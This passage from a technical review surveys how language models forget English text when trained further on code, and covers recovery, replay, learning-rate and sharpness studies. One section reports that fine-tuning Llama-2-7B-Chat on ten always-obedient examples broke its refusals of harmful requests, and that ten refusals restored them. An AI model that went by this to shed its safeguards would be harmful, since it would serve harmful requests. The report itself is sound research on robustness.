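The models trained on the 20% mixture had about 23 billion fewer tokens of C4 than the web-only models, yet after the Python fine-tuning they predicted C4 better at every size, by 0.12, 0.17, 0.42 and 0.005 nats from the smallest model to the largest. They also predicted Python better.

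The full switch worked less well, although it supplied about 45 billion tokens of code, roughly twice as many as the mixture. The 160M model had a C4 loss of 5.37 after the full switch and 5.08 after the mixture, and its Python loss was 2.22 and 2.13, respectively. The mixture also introduced code much earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from keeping text in the data.

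The experiment also leaves out the most important measurement here, how much text the models lost during the 45 billion tokens of pure code. Liu and colleagues give the C4 loss only after the Python fine-tuning, which pushed all the small models to a similarly bad level.

### Models built for programming

Developers were turning text models into coding models years before these experiments. In 2022, Salesforce trained its CodeGen models on general text, then on several programming languages, and finally on Python alone. Meta's Code Llama, from 2023, began as the general model Llama 2. CodeGen is a useful natural experiment because Salesforce released a checkpoint after each stage, so anyone can test all three on the same English text.

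Harmon and colleagues compared Alibaba's more recent Qwen2.5 models with Qwen2.5-Coder, the versions that Alibaba trained further on very large amounts of code. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as common sense, logic, language and science, and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong, using their correction for lucky guesses. The prompt included several worked examples to show the models the answer format.

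The table's first three result columns are percentages of all questions. The last column is the share of forgotten answers divided by the share of questions that the original model answered correctly other than by chance.

| Model size | Forgotten | Gained | Known before code | Forgotten, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 | 50.9 | 13% |
| 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 | 13% |
| 14B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 71.8 | 11% |
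| 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 74.6 | 9% |

Gains cancelled most of the losses, so a comparison of average accuracy would show only the net fall of 1.3 to 3.8 points. The first column shows no clear trend with model size, but the larger models gave more correct answers to begin with and lost a smaller share of them.

The losses were fairly even across subjects. The "culture" category, with questions about sports and film recommendations, had the largest or second-largest loss at every model size. In some categories, losses varied erratically with model size. In "knowledge", the 14B model forgot 13.7% and the 32B model only 3.8%, so differences between sizes within one category deserve little weight.

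Harmon and colleagues also tested a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which forgot 12.9%, compared with 7.6% for the coding model of the same size. In the loss measurements on Pythia and Qwen2.5-0.5B, by contrast, training on mathematics did less damage than training on code. The domain alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model forgets, and the details of each company's training may matter more.

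NVIDIA trained its Nemotron code reasoning models on worked solutions to programming problems, starting from models already trained to follow instructions. The 7B model forgot 17.7% and the 14B model 14.9%, about twice as much as the Qwen coding models. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of this to weaker instruction-following. The Nemotron models often put the answer inside Python code, or answered with a number when the question called for a letter.

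### English about software

Programmers also write a lot of English, and training on it is a much smaller change of domain than training on code. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, collected GitHub issues, Stack Overflow posts, Jira tickets and research paper abstracts, and masked the blocks of code. They continued pretraining sixteen existing models, with 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of this text. They used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and took no special measures against forgetting.

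SuperGLUE tests general English with tasks such as answering questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. The average score was 61.9% before the training and 62.0% after it. All six general-purpose models that predict the next token (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3.2) stayed within a point of their original scores or improved.

The results were worse for encoders, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden tokens in a text. RoBERTa base lost 4.6 points and ModernBERT large lost 5.6. ModernBERT was 1.1 points above its original score after 2.9 billion tokens but had fallen below it after 3.3 billion. Peña and Herbold suggest that forgetting can happen quickly, but they used only one seed and acknowledge that the drop might be due to chance.

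This effect looks mild, given that training used more than eighty times as many tokens as most of the Pythia runs. One reason may be that the models had little to learn. Scores for the GPT-2 and Llama models on a benchmark of software-engineering text changed by between −0.9 and +1.5 points. Peña and Herbold think such text was probably common in the original training data, and training changes a model less when it already predicts the new data well. The test could also miss some forgetting, because they fine-tuned each model on each SuperGLUE task before scoring it. This gave the model a chance to recover abilities that would have looked worse in a direct measurement of text loss.

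The coding models in the study scored higher on SuperGLUE after training on English about software. Code Llama 7B rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, and StarCoder2 3B, which had trained mostly on code, rose from 56.9% to 64.0%. Peña and Herbold attribute the gains to the small share of ordinary language in the models' earlier training. For Code Llama, the extra English could have repaired damage from training on code. But Peña and Herbold did not test Llama 2, the model Code Llama came from, so we can't tell from these scores how much Code Llama had lost.

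### Why small experiments show larger losses

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on forgetting that connects several of these results. Consider K steps of plain gradient descent on code with step size η, and let g_text and g_code be the two gradients at each step. If η is small enough, then

F ≤ −η Σ (g_text · g_code) + βη [L_code(0) − L_code*]

where the sum runs over the K steps, β limits how sharply the text loss can curve, and L_code* is the lowest code loss the model could reach.

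The first term adds up the side effect of each step on the text loss. The second term comes from curvature, which can add at most ½βη²|g_code|² to the text loss in a step of length η|g_code|. The same step also lowers the code loss by at least ½η|g_code|². Since the code loss can't fall below L_code*, the sum of the squared gradients is limited, and so is the total text loss that curvature can add.

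According to this formula, a model that still has a lot to learn about code can forget more, and a larger step size raises the limit further. A model trained on a 20% code mixture starts Python fine-tuning with a lower Python loss, so its second term is smaller, which is consistent with those models' better C4 results. But the formula gives only an upper limit and assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, so it can't predict whether a particular model will lose 0.08 nats or 2 nats.

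Production models probably also benefit from ordinary text in their code phase. Liu and colleagues say it is common to add code and other specialised data late in pretraining while keeping some general text in the mixture. The general text acts as replay, which neither the Pythia runs on code nor the Python fine-tuning included. It is hard to judge how much this helped Qwen2.5-Coder, because Harmon and colleagues compare the finished models and do not report the proportions of text and code.

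Larger models seem to forget less, but the improvement isn't steady. Pythia-160M forgot more than twice as much as Pythia-410M after training on code, even at a third of the learning rate, while Pythia-1.4B forgot at least as much as the 410M model. The 6.9B and 12B models were trained on Korean instead of code. With 40 million tokens and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, training on Korean raised the loss on earlier text by 1.45 nats in Pythia-160M and about 0.1 nats in the 6.9B and 12B models.

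Han and colleagues warn against treating the largest models as immune to forgetting, because 40 million tokens is very little training for models that size. When they extended the Korean training, forgetting in the 12B model grew from 0.044 nats at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million, at a lower learning rate. In the 6.9B model, it grew from 0.238 to 0.311 by 80 million tokens and then stayed about there. Commercial code-training phases are far longer than either run.

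The remaining difference is in what the studies measure. A multiple-choice score can stay the same while held-out loss rises, and it also depends on the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues retested the coding models without worked examples, using the chat format meant for instruction-following models, they found much more apparent forgetting, largely because the models tended to answer with code.

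Even among accuracy tests, the measured loss can differ several-fold from one test to another. Han and colleagues tested two Pythia models on five benchmarks after training on mathematics with 1% of earlier text mixed in. The 1.4B model lost 8.3 points on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage, but only 1.5 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun references. The 6.9B model lost only 1.1 points on LAMBADA, and its largest loss was 5.4 points on HellaSwag, which involves choosing a sensible continuation.

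The evidence that production coding models lose little therefore comes from their answers to questions. None of these studies measured such a model's loss on held-out text before and after its code phase. Anyone could do this for Qwen2.5-Coder without new training, because Alibaba has released the model from before the code phase and the one from after it, and both can be run on the same sample of English.

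## Is the earlier text erased or only harder to reach?

A rise in text loss after training on code is consistent with at least three changes inside the model. The parameters may no longer contain the information needed to predict English. The model may still form the same internal representations of English sentences but no longer turn them into English predictions. Or it may still predict English well once it has enough evidence that a passage is English, but assign too high a probability to code at the start of every passage.

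If the information is gone, the model has to relearn it from data. In the other two cases, a short repair might be enough. Several tests help tell the cases apart.

| Test | Information gone | Represented but unused | Too much weight on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on earlier text | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Probe of hidden states | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| More earlier text as context | Little help | Little help | Loss returns to near its old level |
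| Training on a handful of examples | Little help | May restore much | May restore much |

Hidden states are the vectors that each layer passes to the next, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### How much can a wrong expectation cost?

An idealised calculation suggests that a wrong expectation about the domain can explain only a small rise in loss. Suppose a model contains an intact predictor for text and another for code, and weights them by the probability of each domain given what it has read so far. Let π be the probability of text before the first token. For a whole document x,

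P(x) = π P_text(x) + (1 − π) P_code(x) ≥ π P_text(x)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln P_text(x) + ln(1/π)

The wrong expectation therefore adds at most ln(1/π) nats to the total loss on a document, however long it is. If training on code had lowered π to one in a million, the added loss would be at most 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens, well below the 0.08 nats of the mildest code result in the previous section. The added loss would also fall mostly on the first few tokens, so plotting loss against position in the document would reveal it.

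A real transformer may not correct its predictions this well. For instance, training on code also lowers the scores of words that never occur in code, and a few English sentences may not raise them again. This doesn't seem to be a simple offset that can be removed afterwards, because Han and colleagues reversed less than 5% of the forgetting when they edited the affected rows of the output embeddings after training.

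### Two timescales of forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured a model's outputs and its hidden states throughout training. They began with an artificial language so that they would know exactly which rules had produced each sequence. A sequence starts as one symbol, which turns into a pair of symbols. Each of those turns into another pair, and four rounds produce 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols, and at each level a symbol could turn into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belonged to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the original symbol.

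The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training, without replay, on sequences that used only the remaining rules.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from one half to nearly zero. Rules governing neighbouring tokens disappeared first, and rules higher in the tree followed. The time it took for rules at level ℓ to disappear grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of alternatives left per symbol.

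Luo and colleagues replaced one pair in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means that the model still represents the two pairs as equivalent. The similarity stayed near 1 after the deleted rules had disappeared from the output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

Prediction loss followed the same two schedules. On sequences made entirely with deleted rules, the loss on the last token rose early. When deleted rules appeared only in the context and the last token followed from rules still in use, the loss stayed close to the best possible value until the hidden states began to change. The model could therefore still interpret constructions it had stopped producing.

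More context did not restore the old behaviour. The researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence from the original language, which included the deleted rules, and let it write the second half. The model usually identified the symbol behind the first half correctly, then continued with the rules that remained. This counts against the explanation that the model was temporarily guessing the wrong domain, at least in this artificial language.

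The loss of behaviour and the change in hidden states also appear to have different causes. If each update pushes a parameter in the same direction, t steps at learning rate η move it a distance proportional to ηt. If the updates point in random directions, the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second, so tripling the learning rate should cut it to a third for steady movement and a ninth for random drift. Across three learning rates, the loss of behaviour fitted the prediction for steady movement, and the change in hidden states fitted the one for random drift.

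As a further check, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it no longer lowered the scores of tokens already far below the top one. The output stopped changing, but the hidden states deteriorated on the same schedule. Pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values delayed this deterioration, and a strong enough pull prevented it. Strong weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero, made it happen sooner.

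### English, French and the first hundred steps

The same researchers then trained a model with 34 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of real text. Each document switched at random between English and French from one sentence to the next. They continued training on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

One test of the hidden states compared each French sentence with a copy whose middle words had been shuffled. If the two give nearly the same hidden state, the model no longer encodes much of what makes the sentence coherent. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 training steps. Until then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as a relevant English passage did. By the end of training, French context helped little more than it did in a model that had never trained on French.

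Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on bilingual text, starting from checkpoints at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and measured its loss on French sentences it had never seen. From step 100, the loss returned almost immediately to its original level. From the three later checkpoints, recovery took much longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French.

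These results held when the team removed English instead of French, and the outputs and hidden states also changed at different times in an English-Turkish model. The evidence from larger models is more limited. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on Python files with uniform indentation or string formatting, they found a similar separation between outputs and hidden states only in some cases.

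The hundred steps came to 3.3 million tokens, less than a tenth of the 40 million tokens of code in most of the Pythia runs. A code phase of ordinary length could therefore go well beyond the stage at which recovery is almost immediate. How long that stage lasts will depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the model, so the 100-step figure can't be assumed to hold in other experiments.

Training on a new programming language also differs from English-only training because it adds new patterns to learn, rather than only narrowing the original data by removing French. Luo and colleagues tested something closer to this when they replaced all the rules at one level of the artificial grammar. The model had to relearn the levels above as well, but their probe tested only the new grammar, so the experiment doesn't show whether the old representations survived.

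### Ten refusals and 50,000 biographies

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that much apparent forgetting is a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task, and that the knowledge itself remains.

In one experiment, the researchers took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it on ten examples of an assistant that obeys every instruction. None of the examples was explicitly harmful, but after ten passes the model complied with 99.8% of harmful test requests, up from 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten refusals that the original model had written to other harmful requests, and compliance fell to 0.77%.

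With all ten examples in one batch, ten training steps broke the model's refusals and ten more restored them. Such a small repair could hardly have rebuilt everything the model had learned from its original safety training. But refusing is an unusually simple behaviour, determined by the first few words of a reply. Predicting English depends on a vast number of separate regularities, and ten examples could not cover many of them.

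Zheng and colleagues also report recovery through unrelated training, but it took another full task. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. Its score on classifying statements about monetary policy was 71% just after training on that task, fell to 0% after later training on science questions, and rose to 62% after the next task, arithmetic. Random guessing would have scored well above zero, so the model had probably begun answering in the wrong format.

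A controlled experiment gives better evidence that knowledge survived. The researchers trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, and then on questions about the same people. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

They then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Early in the new task this restored accuracy to nearly 100%, and even at the end of it the figure was 96%. The retraining contained no answers about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those answers from before. It did, though, use questions about some 50,000 people, which is far from a handful. (The same paper proposes freezing the lower layers as a protection, which a later section examines.)

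### Does recovered accuracy mean recovered loss?

The 96% recovery in accuracy doesn't show that text loss recovered by the same amount, because a changed answer format can lower accuracy but can't raise text loss. Accuracy can also return while loss stays high, since the correct token may become the model's top choice again at a lower probability than before.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. For example, one fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the training data only repeated each fact in two fixed formats. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about earlier facts.

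In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. Some of this may be because the later facts gave the model more practice with statements of the same form. A test that scored only the answers would not have detected the remaining gain.

The French retraining experiment comes closest to answering this question for text loss, because it measured loss on new sentences directly. Recovery was almost complete and almost immediate after 100 steps of English training, but not after 1,000. This supports a limited version of Zheng and colleagues' finding. Early forgetting may be largely suppression even when measured by loss, but longer training can remove more than task accuracy shows.

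### Traces that survive more training

Some years earlier, researchers had noticed the difference between failing to reproduce a text and losing every trace of it. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a set of recent blog sentences three times, then trained it on news sentences for up to 100,000 updates. The recall test required the model to complete a sentence from its first half, while the recognition test only required it to assign a lower loss to a sentence from the blog set than to a new one.

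Recall dropped steeply over about the first ten updates and then declined slowly, but it was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Recognition held up much better. With sequences of random words, recall was at chance after about ten updates, but the model still had lower loss on the sequences it had been trained on than on other random ones. Orhan also found that training another model on random words raised its loss on ordinary sentences, and suggested that brief retraining might undo this, but left the question open.

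Later work found traces of this kind across entire pretraining runs. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) compares a language model to a palimpsest, a parchment whose older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. In one example, a single text was inserted into the training of OLMo-2 7B. The loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 nats within 25 steps. After 200 steps it had risen back to between 2.50 and 2.55, so most of the improvement remained.

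In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to test whether one model derives from another. They measured the likelihood that the second model gave to examples from the first model's training data, and checked whether examples from later in that training had higher likelihoods. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and subtracting another model's log-likelihoods removed much of this variation.

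The traces were faint but clearly detectable with enough examples. Correlations between the order of training examples and the likelihood the models assigned to them were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and even a correlation of 0.1 explains only 1% of the variation in ranks. In one test on Pythia models, the order of examples from the first 70,000 training steps could still be detected after 70,000 more steps.

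Severe forgetting may erase even these traces. Three of the Pythia derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, each with 1.4 billion parameters, gave weak results or none. Their loss on the original pretraining data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Loss rose by a similar amount, roughly 2 nats, when the small web-only models in the previous section were fine-tuned on Python.

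Hidden states can also carry a record of training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in turn, using made-up names for the people in them. A probe on the hidden states could tell names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time. After 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, it was still right about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Krasheninnikov et al. suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

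These traces concern particular sentences or names, so they don't show that a model can still predict English well. A faint preference for a sentence seen long ago has almost no effect on loss on new text.

### A stored memory or a good starting point?

A network might relearn English quickly after a code phase even if it kept nothing specific from its earlier English training. Training on any large body of language gives a network features that help it learn more language.

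The French experiment tested this with a control model trained only on English. The control model learned French with less data than a randomly initialised one, so starting from a trained model does help. But the bilingual model at step 100 recovered its French far faster than the control model learned it, and that difference must come from its earlier French training. From step 1,000 onwards, most of the difference was gone, so comparing the bilingual model only with one trained from scratch would have exaggerated how much French it had kept.

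Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied a stricter control to single facts. Zhou divided invented facts into three groups and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each group differently. For the first group, the model learned the correct answers. For the second, it saw the same kinds of names and answers equally often, but never the statement that linked them. For the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou rotated the facts between groups across runs so that no group could benefit from having easier facts. Zhou then trained the model on a stream of other new facts before retraining it on the correct answers.

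Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the right answer against the other plausible ones rose by an average of 0.177 nats more for facts the model had once learned than for facts it had seen only in pieces. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question can't explain the result. In a rougher comparison with a separate pool of facts the model had never seen, prior learning reduced the number of updates needed by about 18%.

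This is good evidence for a modest stored memory. The forgetting was only partial, since the learned facts still led the others by about 0.4 nats in log-odds when retraining began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this lead. Harsher training removed nearly all of the lead but also raised perplexity to about 1,900, which left the model too damaged for a useful test.

An experiment on code would need a similar control, because the savings measure defined earlier compares relearning with the original training, which started from a random network. In that example, relearning took 4 billion tokens and savings were 90%. But suppose a model trained only on code could reach the same text loss with 10 billion tokens of text. Compared with that model, the one trained on text first saves 6 billion tokens, or 60%, and only that saving is evidence that it kept something from the earlier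 text.

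## What makes the loss larger or smaller?

How much text a model forgets during a code phase depends on the state of the model beforehand and on how developers train it on code. The formula given earlier for a small change Δ in the parameters covers both. After long pretraining, only its curvature term matters, and Watts and colleagues write it as

F ≈ ½ |Δ|² κ

where |Δ| is the distance the parameters move and κ is the curvature of the text loss in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times as much forgetting, and halving the curvature halves it. Pretraining largely determines the curvature, before the code phase begins. The learning rate affects how far the parameters move and where they end up. Replay steers them away from directions in which the text loss rises. The formula says nothing about the size of the model, which may impose a limit of its own.

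### Spare capacity

Marek and colleagues argue that a model can run out of room for new information. Transformers typically store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. Developers who want the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing train on about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. But small models need little computing to run, so developers often train them for far longer, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model is nearly full and has to overwrite old information to learn anything new.

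Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models from scratch on various mixtures of English and Spanish web text until they stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The order of training can't explain this, because each model was trained on both languages throughout.

They then trained two English models of the same size on Spanish. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 million in total, and the other on 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion. During the Spanish training, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on earlier text, using several penalty strengths. The model with little pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other lost some of its English for every improvement in Spanish.

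The first model had learned much less English, so it had less to lose, and this result is not a reason to stop pretraining early. A fairer test compared models of different sizes that had all reached the same English loss, and the larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. The failures under a strong penalty, mentioned earlier, occurred in the small or heavily trained models.

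When the researchers repeated the comparison with mathematics as the new domain, penalising changes on pretraining data removed most of the forgetting at every model size and helped much more than using a larger model. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring stored information. The results show that a capacity limit exists, but not how close a large production model is to it.

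### Learning rate and number of steps

Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to an English loss of 3.2 nats, then trained them on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, with or without replay.

Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps and left the forgetting unchanged. Very small steps all follow nearly the same path through the parameters, so making them smaller only slows training.

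Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a similar effect in four models with about a billion parameters each. They trained the models on conversations at several constant learning rates and tested them on six general tasks. When models reached the same loss on the conversations, those trained at higher rates scored lower on the general tasks, and their hidden states had rotated further from the original model's.

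To find out why, the researchers examined points along individual steps during the first 100 updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while the improvement in loss tailed off. Suppose a step of size η lowers the loss by aη − bη² and rotates the hidden states by cη. The rotation per nat of improvement is then

c / (a − bη)

which increases with η. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, a step of 0.2 costs 1.11 units of rotation per nat, and a step of 1 costs 2. Many short steps therefore reach the same loss with less change to the model.

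Luo and colleagues' distinction between steady movement and random drift supports the same conclusion. If learning code takes a fixed amount of steady movement, their formulas imply that the random drift along the way is proportional to √η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower rate produces less drift.

Low learning rates are hard to use in a long code phase. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to update models without retraining them from scratch, which was then the usual practice. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ during training. They then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens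 of German.

Keeping the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ caused the least forgetting, but the model also learned the least German. Raising the rate again and then lowering it, called re-warming and re-decaying, improved learning on both new datasets but increased forgetting of the Pile. The length of the warm-up made little difference after 50 billion tokens. Without any warm-up, though, the loss rose sharply but briefly at the start, so an experimenter who measures peak forgetting should also report the warm-up.

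*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a schedule that adjusts the learning rate to the loss on the current batch. The schedule is based on a bound on the forgetting from a single step. This bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the training loss, so the schedule takes smaller steps on batches with high loss and larger ones as the model converges. In tests on factual knowledge, science and low-resource languages, it cut forgetting by an average of 93% and matched the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For a model new to code, loss is highest at the start, so this schedule would begin with small steps and lengthen them later, whereas conventional schedules shorten them after warm-up.

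### Meeting the new domain early

A developer who knows that a model will later train on code can include some code in pretraining. Earlier results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this helps, since models whose pretraining included code kept more of their web text. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in more detail in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, though with music, chemistry and instruction-following rather than code.

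They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of C4 web text, and mixed music texts into the data for some of the models. Music made up at most about 3% of the tokens, which fits the "few %" that *Mix Early, Forget Less* recommends. They then trained every model on music until it stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry.

Just after the music phase, all the models predicted music about equally well. The models that had seen more music during pretraining predicted it better, but only after the chemistry phase. In wider sweeps of the training settings, the models with early exposure also had lower C4 loss at the same music loss. This result is the most relevant to text and code because C4 is the original domain.

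The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total. To separate timing from quantity, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music data and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of the data into pretraining raised music loss just after the music phase but lowered it after the chemistry phase. Early exposure therefore helps a model retain the domain even when it replaces later training.

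They explain this with a simplified network that multiplies two layers of weights. Suppose one feature is useful only for music, and its strength is the product uv of one weight from each layer. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so neither weight can start to grow. A network pretrained without music therefore has to learn music by altering features it also uses for general text. A small amount of music in pretraining is enough to start the separate feature. Later training on music can then use that feature, and training on chemistry does not change it.

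Real networks are not linear, and their weights are seldom exactly zero, so this is only a possible mechanism. A larger model provides some supporting evidence. Feng and colleagues further trained a version of OLMo-2 7B, already trained on instructions, on chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 instruction examples. Among examples that this version predicted equally well before the chemistry training, those that had been easy for the original base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as those that had been hard.

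The benefit of early exposure was less consistent at 1 billion parameters. In one sequence, from web text to instructions to music, it did not noticeably improve retention of the instructions, although it still helped with C4. Early exposure is also available only to those who control pretraining, because code can't be added to the original mixture of a finished model.

### A flatter starting point

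Pretraining can also reduce the curvature κ directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the method Watts and colleagues used in the StarCoder comparison described earlier, looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over |ε| ≤ ρ of L_text(θ + ε)

so the text loss has to stay low even after the worst small change ε. In practice, each step first moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters. Computing two gradients roughly doubles the cost of pretraining.

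In that comparison, the sharpness-aware model forgot roughly a fifth as much as the ordinary one. Both had been pretrained on 192 billion tokens, and the advantage was smaller after shorter pretraining. Watts and colleagues also measured curvature along the path the parameters took during training on code, and found it was lower in the sharpness-aware models. This supports their explanation, although the formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially at high learning rates.

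Pretraining at a higher learning rate is a way to get a flatter model with less compute. For a loss of ½λx² in a single parameter x, where λ is the curvature, a gradient step of size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before, so training can't settle there. A high learning rate therefore rules out sharp minima, and lowering it lets the model move into them. Rofin and colleagues trace the extra forgetting after long pretraining to the final decay of the learning rate, but they note that nobody has proved that language models, with their more complicated optimizers, follow the same rule.

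Watts and colleagues' experiments with StarCoder fit this account. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining gave a better tradeoff between learning code and forgetting text, even when they made the model worse at text before it was trained on code. Lowering the rate over only the last 5% of pretraining gave the best tradeoff, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest text loss before the code training.

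Sharpness-aware training is also best used during the final decay. Using it only there, in the last 10% of pretraining, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the training compute. In a larger test, the researchers took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either the usual optimizer or the sharpness-aware one. The sharpness-aware model started slightly behind on general benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2, but lost 31% less after training on mathematics problems and 35% less after training on instructions. It had no advantage after training on music. The researchers did not test code at this scale, so the evidence for code comes from models of 20 to 150 million parameters.

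Capacity and sharpness are competing explanations for why longer pretraining leads to more forgetting. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because when Watts and colleagues compared models of the same size and text loss, those trained with sharpness-aware optimization forgot less. Marek and colleagues found the same for models pretrained at higher learning rates. But flatness doesn't add capacity, and the small model trained on English and Spanish together from the start still couldn't predict both well. Capacity probably sets the minimum possible forgetting, while sharpness and the learning rate determine how much more occurs in a particular run.

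### Replaying the original text

Replay has the most evidence behind it as a way to reduce forgetting. It keeps some of the earlier text in every batch while the model trains on code. Other approaches change the model before the code phase starts, by making it larger, preparing it better or training it to a flatter minimum of the loss.

Ibrahim and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. The table shows the 405-million-parameter model after the German phase. Before that phase, its loss on the Pile was 2.17.

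| Share of replay | Pile loss | Forgetting, nats | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 0.07 | 1.22 |

Using 1% replay removed more than half of the forgetting and barely raised the German loss. Going from 25% to 50% reduced forgetting by only another 0.09 nats and raised the German loss by 0.06. With 25% replay, the average of the losses on the earlier text and on German was 1.75, the same as for a model trained from scratch on all 500 billion tokens. A developer who already had the earlier model would have needed to train it on only 200 billion more tokens to reach that average.

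Switching to SlimPajama, the milder change, caused 0.27 nats of forgetting without replay and 0.06 with 5% replay. A model 25 times as large, with about 10 billion parameters, forgot only slightly less, 0.23 nats without replay and 0.04 with it. Replay therefore reduced forgetting by about 80% at both sizes.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison for models trained on English, then French, then German. A 560-million-parameter model with 25% replay finished with an average loss of 2.40 across the three languages, compared with 2.50 for a 1-billion-parameter model without replay.

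According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used replay in a very large code phase, training its DeepSeek-V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens, of which 30% were replay. Training started from a checkpoint taken before the learning rate had decayed, which avoided re-warming. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. This shows that combining replay with such a checkpoint can work, but there was no matching run without replay to show how much the replay contributed.

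### A scaling law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula that predicts forgetting from the size of the model, the amount of new data and the share of replay:

F = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of different tokens in the new dataset and p the share of replay. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each domain. For code from GitHub, α is 0.61, β is 0.33, A is 85, B is 1,512 and E is 0.05.

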